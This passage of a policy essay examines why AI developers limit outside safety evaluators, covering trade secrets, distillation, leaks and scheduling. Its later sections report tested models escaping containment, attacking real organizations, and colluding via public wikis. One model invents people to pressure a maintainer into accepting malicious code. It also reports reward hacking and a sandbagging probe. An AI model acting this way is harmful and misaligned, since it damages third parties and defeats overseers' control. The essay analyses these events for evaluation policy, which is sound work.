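Trade-secret law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. If a rival learns from a public report only that something is possible, and then works out how to do it, it has not broken the law. A company may therefore want to withhold even a single number that looks harmless to outsiders.

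### Distillation and hidden reasoning

Companies can also lose their advantage through a model's answers. In distillation, a developer copies a stronger model's abilities by sending it many questions, collecting the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the raw reasoning, the copy can learn the intermediate steps as well as the results.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how well a smaller model can learn from a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek trained a mid-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1, and it then solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale trial and error solved 47%. Later that month, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a copier may need far fewer examples. They trained another Qwen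 model on 1,000 questions with reasoning text from one of Google's Gemini models, and it beat a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Their starting model was already strong, so the examples probably drew out existing abilities more than they taught new ones.

When OpenAI released the o1 preview in September 2024, it showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Evaluators checking for deception need the raw text, but a long evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a reasoning model on only 1,000 examples, using reasoning text from a Google model.

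A few extracts in a published report would be of little use for distillation, but they might give a rival hints about how the company trained the model. Sato, a METR researcher, said that METR's report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts of this kind and that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese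 ‘distillation’* (2026) adds that the companies see imitations of their chatbots as a possible threat to national security.

Competitors rarely help one another like this, so the fear of copying is probably sincere. But the copiers Anthropic described used ordinary customer accounts. An evaluator with black-box access to a released model sees only what a copier could get by paying for a subscription. Companies therefore have good reason to guard raw reasoning and unreleased models against distillation, but distillation is a poor reason to keep independent researchers away from a product already on sale.

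### Evaluators who work inside the company

According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. A company can check a report before publication, but that doesn't stop evaluators from remembering what they saw. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

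People do steal AI secrets. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about its AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding was an employee, though, and AI companies already take this risk with thousands of others. Many leave for competitors, and California, where several leading developers are based, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

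Six METR staff at Anthropic add little to the number of people who could leak trade secrets. But each of them might have more to leak than a typical employee, because most employees know their own part of the work well, while an evaluator tries to understand the whole company.

An evaluator may also work with several companies. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, for a first phase of embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. METR now has embedded work at two direct competitors. A rule against one organization working at both would force METR to give one up, and few others are qualified to replace it. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR could keep both by using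 separate teams. Neither rule would stop an evaluator from moving to the other company a month after finishing at the first, so a waiting period might protect secrets better.

Observers would probably damage the evaluation more. They could prevent someone from copying a file, but staff may not talk frankly about a safety problem while a colleague listens. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 gave employees at least some reason for caution. OpenAI said the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

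One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether he revealed anything a competitor could use. An employee who followed the dispute might still decide to tell evaluators less.

### What the industry proposes

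Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how the developers want to share information with evaluators. The Forum recommends giving assessors relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of a model, but limiting this to "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also says assessors should first show that they can keep what they receive secure, through strict data-handling rules, confidentiality agreements and access controls.

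How much access an assessor needs depends on the type of assessment. An assessor who repeats a company's tests may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. One who brings new methods needs fewer documents but more time with the model, and perhaps a version with limited safety training. The Forum acknowledges that perfect replication may be impossible where it would reveal techniques that depend on company secrets, or would require infrastructure the company can't share securely.

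Giving people only the access they need is a standard rule in computer security, and it works well when everyone knows the task in advance. It suits checking a particular claim much better than the open-ended investigation that Cotra recommends. The company also has an interest in reading "necessary" narrowly. Anthropic's later offer of employee-like access went well beyond the Forum's minimum, which suggests that a developer can share much more when it wants to.

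### How auditors and METR keep secrets

Auditors in other fields have handled competitors' secrets for a long time. The accounting firm EY has audited Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta for years, although they compete with one another. Contracts and professional rules forbid its staff to pass on what they learn, and a firm that broke them could lose its clients and its license. International inspectors also visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on protecting confidential information.

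The comparison with accountants has limits. Financial records show a rival how much a company earns but usually not how to build its product. AI evaluators also have no professional license to lose, though they can lose their reputation. If METR leaked one developer's secrets, the others would probably stop working with it, and it would lose most of what makes its research distinctive.

METR has built much of the protection for confidential information itself. Its February 2026 description of these measures sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public information to projects that it keeps separate from most of its staff. Each non-public model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its outputs. They use a private copy of METR's analysis code for each evaluation. METR also checks new employees' backgrounds, has them practice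 deflecting questions about what they know, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

Some of the rules cover less obvious leaks. Saying that METR doesn't have access to a certain model can reveal something by exclusion, and a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room can give information away. METR also warns staff about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge, and tells them not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Companies have good reason to want that last rule, but it leaves some of the best-informed outsiders less free to speak publicly than commentators with no inside access.

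In August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Its outside security certification, SOC 2 Type I, covers whether its controls are well designed at a given moment, so a company might reasonably ask for evidence that they work over time. That concern would justify demanding better security from METR, but hardly excluding it.

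### When the secret is also the evidence

The contracts and codenames that can keep a secret from rivals also keep it from everyone else. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In the pathogen example, an evaluator can report that dangerous prompts exist without including them, but it may be impossible to report a fact about training without revealing the secret.

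METR's work on research acceleration is the clearest case. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. To find out whether AI was responsible, METR had to rule out the simpler explanation that Anthropic was using more computing power. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Checking this would require figures for Anthropic's computing power and its models' performance over time, which a competitor could use to work out how efficiently Anthropic trains its models.

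Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing it. Much of this material also had more than one plausible interpretation. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Other experts might interpret the redacted evidence differently if they could see it.

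Anthropic plans to address this by giving evaluators deep access and having them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Where it withholds the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment instead of the company's. That is an improvement, because an evaluator such as METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. Letting a second evaluator independently examine the same records would help further, without revealing them to competitors.

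Pesticide makers faced a similar conflict decades ago, when American regulators needed health and safety data that the companies regarded as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that such data could be a company's property. But it held that a company that submits data knowing the law allows their disclosure can't claim compensation when the government discloses them. So the law can allow the public to see safety data even when the data are commercially valuable.

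### Whether secrecy is a form of self-protection

Keeping secrets from competitors is a different motive from fear of lawsuits or bad press, though both are loosely self-protection. A company guarding its methods wants to hide them even if they would make it look good, not just to conceal bad findings. Nearly every business has trade secrets, and people don't assume a drinks manufacturer is covering up a hazard because it won't publish a recipe.

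Evaluators who have seen the hidden material sometimes agree with the company's reason for withholding it. In March 2026, METR reviewed five redactions in one of Anthropic's risk reports and thought "intellectual property protection" was an appropriate label for four of them (METR, 2026). It found no intellectual property in one redacted passage but accepted that the passage was commercially sensitive.

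"Commercially sensitive" is a much broader category than "trade secret", which makes it hard to tell whether a company using the term is protecting trade secrets or avoiding consequences. The term covers a training method that competitors could use, but also proof that a model's safeguards fail, because customers might leave. A company has an ordinary business reason to withhold the training method, but if it withholds the proof on the same grounds, it is protecting itself from the consequences of the finding.

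## The case that outside testing can itself enable misuse

A company could want to restrict outside testing even if it had nothing to hide and no rivals to worry about, because a careless tester might let criminals use a model that can help them make a biological weapon. The people harmed would have had no say in whether the tester got access, whereas the loss from a leaked trade secret falls mostly on the company that owned it.

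To learn the worst a model can do, evaluators need a version without safeguards and the skill to get dangerous work out of it. The most informative tests therefore give the most dangerous version of the model to the people most able to misuse it. A company can recover from an embarrassing report or a lost secret, but some misuse, such as the release of a pathogen, could do permanent damage. If the harm could be that large, a company may be right to refuse a test even when it would very probably have gone well.

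### Testers who misuse a model

An evaluator who tests models for biological weapons risks may have a doctorate in biology, plenty of time to experiment, and a model that answers any question, a combination few criminals have. People who study a danger have also sometimes been suspected of causing it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

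No outside evaluator is publicly known to have deliberately used a model without safeguards to do harm. This is only modestly reassuring, because few people have had such access, and none for very long. But an AI company's own staff have the same opportunity as its evaluators, and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a long-time employee of a US Army biodefense lab.

Companies also give models with reduced safeguards to people who aren't testing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that some early-access partners use such models for defensive security work, and that Claude Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for the partners who have it. A company that accepts this risk for its partners needs another reason to refuse it for evaluators. It might argue that its partners are large firms with security departments, while many evaluators are small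 nonprofits.

### Stolen credentials

Testers usually access a model over the internet with a digital key from the developer. Anyone who steals the key can use the model too. The thief doesn't get the model's weights, so the developer can end the access by cancelling the key, but a few days with a model whose safeguards are off might be enough to do serious damage.

An attacker stole METR's key for public models and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) explains that in March one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a software fault silently disabled the login check. The attacker found the server, took the key and ran up usage worth about $600,000. METR's evaluations often use models heavily and produce odd error messages, so the heavy usage and errors didn't stand out. The developer had also provided the usage for free, so METR had no bill or spending limit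 that might have exposed or stopped the theft.

METR's internal barriers worked as designed, and this researcher had no key for an unreleased model or one with its safeguards turned off. Three weeks with such a key would have been much worse.

The hackers who probed METR's systems in May appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally put some outputs from sensitive models in a database that outsiders could, in principle, reach. An independent researcher found and reported the fault, and METR believes the hackers never found it. If they had, they would have obtained those outputs but not the ability to use the models.

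The clearest known leak of a restricted model didn't involve a safety evaluator. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but considered it too dangerous for general release and limited access to about 40 companies that would use it to improve their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat group gained access the same day, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence that the breach had affected its core systems.

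David Lindner, a security executive at another firm, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". This supports the general worry about sharing dangerous models. But Anthropic had shared this model with companies that wanted to use it, and far more widely than any developer is known to have shared a model with evaluators. No leak of a restricted model through an outside safety evaluator is publicly known.

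### How much risk a few more people add

Lindner argues that each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. The size of the increase depends on how many people already have access.

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that none of 30 testers causes one is 0.999^30, or about 97%. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 3% a year, which a company might well consider too high for a dangerous model.

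But if 3,000 employees have the same access, the chance of a leak in a given year is already 95.0% without the testers, and adding them raises it only to 95.2%. The testers change the outcome only if no employee causes a leak that year (a 5% chance) and a tester does (a 3% chance), and the chance of both is about 0.15%.

This assumes that testers are as careful as employees, that the first leak does all the damage, and that all 3,000 employees can use the dangerous version. The last assumption is doubtful, because a sensible company would limit a safeguards-off model to a small group. A company with a 95% yearly chance of a leak would also have much more serious security problems than outside testing. The table shows the results for fewer employees, and for testers who are ten times as likely as employees to cause a leak.

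| Employees with access | No testers | 30 equally careful testers | 30 testers with ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 12.2% | 33.1% |

The argument that testers add almost no risk is therefore strongest for models that a company already shares widely. For a model that only 100 employees can use, 30 careless testers more than triple the risk. The company could reasonably refuse them, or admit fewer and check their security first.

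The number of testers can also be a misleading measure of risk, because people who work together usually share computer systems. If a thief can steal everyone's access by breaking into one organization, 30 testers at one well-run evaluator may be safer than ten testers spread across ten evaluators.

### What a published finding can teach

An "information hazard" is true information that could help someone do harm, such as a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a method for generating such prompts automatically. They developed it on models that anyone could download, but some of the prompts also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. They had warned the companies before publishing, but a method that works on many models is harder to defend against than a single prompt.

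A report can also help attackers by explaining how a company's defenses work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the documents reviewers need must balance completeness with security, particularly when they describe safeguards, because the details could help people bypass those safeguards. But leaving details out makes the review harder, because reviewers can't judge whether several layers of defense would all fail together unless they know what the layers are.

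A published test result can help an attacker even if the evaluator leaves out the prompts. If an evaluator reports which of six models gives a novice the most help with a pathogen, anyone planning an attack learns which one to use. But companies often publish test results about biological and cyber risk in their own system cards, so they evidently think some findings of this kind are worth releasing.

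They have also published detailed accounts of attacks by their own models. Anthropic released the transcript of an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems, so that other researchers could build on its analysis, and OpenAI published a full technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw and give it time to make repairs before they publish. AI evaluators can do the same, though a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When a flaw can be fixed, the risk of misuse justifies delaying publication and removing some details, but it rarely justifies keeping the flaw secret permanently.

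### Tests that reached real organizations

The most serious known harm from testing was accidental. AI companies often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. In 2026, models in such tests attacked real organizations. Most of those tests involved Irregular, a private firm that builds and runs them for AI companies.

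Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during testing. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test environment was online by mistake. Anthropic checked about 141,000 test runs and found six with break-ins across the three incidents. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

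OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also broken into a real website during an Irregular test, because the site had the same name as the test's fictional target. A Meta model hacked another company during testing, which a Meta spokesperson blamed on "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). People familiar with the test told The Information that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to the Wall Street Journal article quoted by Willison (2026).

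The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

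The table also includes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which happened during the company's own testing.

| Model | Who ran the test | Safeguards off | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Anthropic, in a test Irregular built | Cyber safeguards | Broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, in a test Irregular built | Cyber safeguards | Took login details and data from a company, and deleted records |
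| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in a test Irregular built | Cyber safeguards | Ran malicious software on 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic research model | Anthropic, in a test Irregular built | Cyber safeguards | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI | Cyber filters | Attempted attacks on real people and projects; AISI found no resulting harm |
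| OpenAI model | Irregular | Some, to measure ability | Broke into a website and used its login details |
| OpenAI research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Some, to measure ability | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems, and took some private data |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta, with Irregular | Not specified | Broke into a company and changed its internal systems |
| Google Gemini | Irregular | Not specified | Entered three companies' systems; Google says it did no harm |

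Anthropic had removed the usual monitoring and the filters that block cyberattacks in its released products, but had left the models' safety training in place. It later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Removing the filters therefore contributed to the harm, and testers using the public product would have been much less likely to cause it.

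Such accidents are hard to prevent because testers run these exercises so often. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But the firm typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, with about 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. If the rate were one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Incidents are also hard to spot because a model attacking a real company looks much like one following the exercise's instructions. A company worried about this would reasonably ask how a tester isolates and monitors its runs, as well as how many people it employs.

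However, these incidents were accidents rather than misuse in the usual sense, because nobody was trying to cause harm. They support the broader claim that testing powerful models can be dangerous, but they don't show that testers help criminals.

Most of the tests in the table also provide little evidence about independent evaluation. Irregular calls the AI companies its customers, and in Anthropic's case it supplied the environment for tests that Anthropic ran itself, so its work is closer to second-party than third-party evaluation. Only the UK institute's test was clearly a third-party evaluation.

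### Whether outsiders make testing more dangerous

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence against the idea that keeping tests inside a company keeps them safe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests in which agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline. The agents worked together, broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. This was the most extensive intrusion in the table, and it did not result from an outside tester's security lapse.

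Outside testers were not always slower than AI companies to notice a problem. AISI's agents began their unauthorized activity on July 25, and its security staff detected it on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. OpenAI's agents were using stolen Hugging Face credentials by July 10, but the company's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. But neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed the January incident until Anthropic looked for it in August. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so it relied on general security monitoring.

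Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to treating these cases as the same kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Irregular's environment was online by mistake, and AISI allowed internet access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin says. If he is right, a company should judge a test by its monitoring, whoever runs it.

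More cases from inside companies came to light in the autumn. Willison's running list includes an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a public source of software, and messages that OpenAI agents in training exchanged through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation then confirmed that OpenAI agents had edited its sites and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. These cases weaken any claim that developers can be trusted to contain their models while outsiders can't. They don't prove that outsiders are equally safe, since companies do far more testing and training than evaluators and would have more accidents even with better controls.

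Companies responded to the incidents by tightening the terms of outside testing. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and paused its own more briefly. By August 31, it had resumed the outside tests with new requirements, such as live monitoring and no internet access by default. It conceded that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The companies evidently thought the danger was manageable, but whether evaluators can still do good work under these conditions depends on how secure access is designed.

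Anthropic also agreed to let METR, another outside group, investigate its four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The company therefore probably did not blame outsiders in general for the accidents.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the incidents show why independent verification is necessary. Freedman leads Fathom, an AI governance organization, and Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In August they wrote that the public knew of the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. This was not quite true of OpenAI, since Hugging Face had itself detected and announced the intrusion, though without naming OpenAI.

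Their larger point looked stronger a month later. Google had known since July that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, but disclosed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Willison writes that Google said the incidents didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that the company was real. Google may have been right about the harm, but nobody outside could check until the newspaper asked. An evaluator with the right to publish could have told the public sooner.

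### What testers can do that customers can't

The misuse argument applies much less to uninvited researchers. A criminal who wants to try dangerous prompts can open an account, so denying a researcher an account protects nobody. Restricting researchers is equally pointless when anyone can download the model, as with DeepSeek's.

A company can still have trouble telling a researcher from a criminal. A researcher who spends a week trying to get instructions for growing a pathogen looks as suspicious as a criminal doing the same, and a company would be negligent to ignore either. This is a good reason to suspend the account while checking who the person is, but not to ban the person after learning that the work is legitimate. It is also hard to see how misuse risk could justify terms of service that forbid research on whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some customers than to others.

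At the other extreme, embedded evaluators may do much of their work, such as interviewing staff and reading records of past incidents, without using a dangerous model. Some of those records could help an attacker, so a company has reason to control how evaluators store and publish them. But a criminal would gain very little from learning that a manager had overruled a safety team, so a company would need a reason other than misuse risk to hide that from evaluators.

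## Practical and political reasons that fit none of the three

A company with no fear of the findings, no secrets to guard and no worry about misuse would still find outside testing inconvenient. Its staff have to set up the access, answer the evaluators' questions and fix whatever breaks, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Governments can also obstruct testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers.

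### The last few days before a release

Outside evaluators usually get only days with a new model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest access period on the paper's scale is more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again.

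Waiting that long could be expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each day's delay would cost a little over $9 million in revenue, and three extra weeks would cost about $194 million.

But evaluators can start on unfinished versions while the company is still training and testing the model. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Late training can change a model, so the evaluators would still need some time with the final version, but much less.

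A company can use a shortage of time as a pretext, because it chooses both the release date and when evaluators start. The excuse is more believable if a rival's launch forced the company to hurry and its own testers also had to rush, and less believable if the company stops the evaluators from finishing their work after the release.

Staff time is a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that setting up secure access takes experienced people, whom a company may not have or may need elsewhere. For a company of Anthropic's size, this is mostly a hiring decision, although people who understand both frontier models and security are hard to find quickly.

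The lack of standards adds to the work. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so companies and evaluators must negotiate the terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. The middle level, for models much more capable than their predecessors, adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. The highest gives evaluators full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Agreeing on levels like these and having one employee coordinate each evaluation would probably remove much of the burden.

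### What can go wrong with a test

A company might also distrust the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains why AI agents are harder to test than chatbots. An agent's score depends partly on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task in one harness but not in another. The score also depends on how much computation the tester pays for. When AISI gave models ten times as much text to work with in its hacking tests, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit.

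The table lists the main problems that OpenAI describes.

| Problem | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harness or small budget | The model lacks tools, memory or attempts that a real user could give it | Too low |
| Reward hacking | The model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring | Too high |
| Refusal | The model declines to do the task | Too low |
| Contamination | The model saw the answers in training or finds them online | Too high |
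| Broken task | The task is impossible, ambiguous or wrongly scored | Usually too low |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Too low |

These errors can be large. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. The model may have answered correctly out of honesty or because it thought it was being watched.

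Commercial evaluators' tests have gaps too. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the prompt. National Public Radio reached a similar view of the field that autumn. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that there are many questions about the state of the science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

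A company can have an honest reason to worry about a published result, because the result may be wrong in either direction. OpenAI asks for better reports rather than fewer tests. Most of the remedies also require more from the company, such as larger budgets, access to the model's reasoning text, model versions that don't refuse requests, and time for people to read the transcripts. A company that gives evaluators a few days with its public product helps cause the weaknesses it then cites to dismiss their findings.

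### Disputes over the evaluators

Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to these companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR.

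METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well placed to evaluate its models. This is a reasonable defense of hiring them, but an evaluator may still go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer.

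The two complaints imply opposite errors, since an evaluator too friendly with the companies would understate the danger and one committed to the view that AI may destroy humanity would overstate it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report show no consistent tendency either way, as they were reassuring on some points and critical on others.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is more worried about how these ties look. Some funders of evaluators also fund groups that campaign for governments to rely on evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of trying to create business for their allies. Leicht would turn evaluators into ordinary companies with no stake in the policy debate, and have governments or independent groups commission their work. That would help only if someone other than the AI companies chose and paid the evaluators.

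The other candidates also have problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would expose trade secrets to competitors. A company that sincerely objects to METR's connections can name another qualified evaluator it would accept. If it rejects every evaluator for a different reason, the objection is probably a pretext.

### Who has to prove what

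Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI have the opposite complaint, that evaluators are too useful to the companies. At present, a developer can carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Because experts can't agree on whether advanced AI might kill everyone, these campaigners think the developer should have to prove its work safe first, as an aircraft manufacturer must before a new design carries passengers. Evaluators can't supply that proof, and AISI itself says its tests aren't meant to designate any system as safe.

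Leicht makes a milder version of this criticism, arguing that people will learn to ignore alarming results if companies keep releasing the models anyway. Leicht would like evaluations to end with a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this" to "release it without limits".

Evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public, though, and it stays there until a legislature moves it. A law requiring proof of safety would still need people able to judge the proof. But the campaigners are right that a test with no consequences requires little of a company. Their argument gives companies some reason to welcome such tests and none to resist them.

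### How the UK institute lost early access

AISI cannot require companies to submit models for testing. It relies on them to volunteer, and until September 2026 the leading American developers generally did. In April 2026, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network.

On September 1 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organizations got access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and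 that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. Anthropic didn't explain why it had left AISI out.

The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

At that point, outsiders could reasonably have suspected that the reason was embarrassment or misuse risk, because AISI had reported Mythos 5's unauthorized actions only weeks earlier. Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 was different, since AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though it too was limited to selected American organizations.

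Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) noted that Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access" on September 9. This counts against fear of embarrassment as the motive, since METR could embarrass the company just as badly. METR is also American, and British officials feared that Washington was becoming the only reviewer of frontier AI.

Politico reported a political explanation on September 24: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as the policy for every new frontier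 model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House didn't respond.

Two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) says the request also covered these models. Anthropic had clearly withheld Mythos 5.1, but it was uncertain from the reports whether OpenAI had withheld anything.

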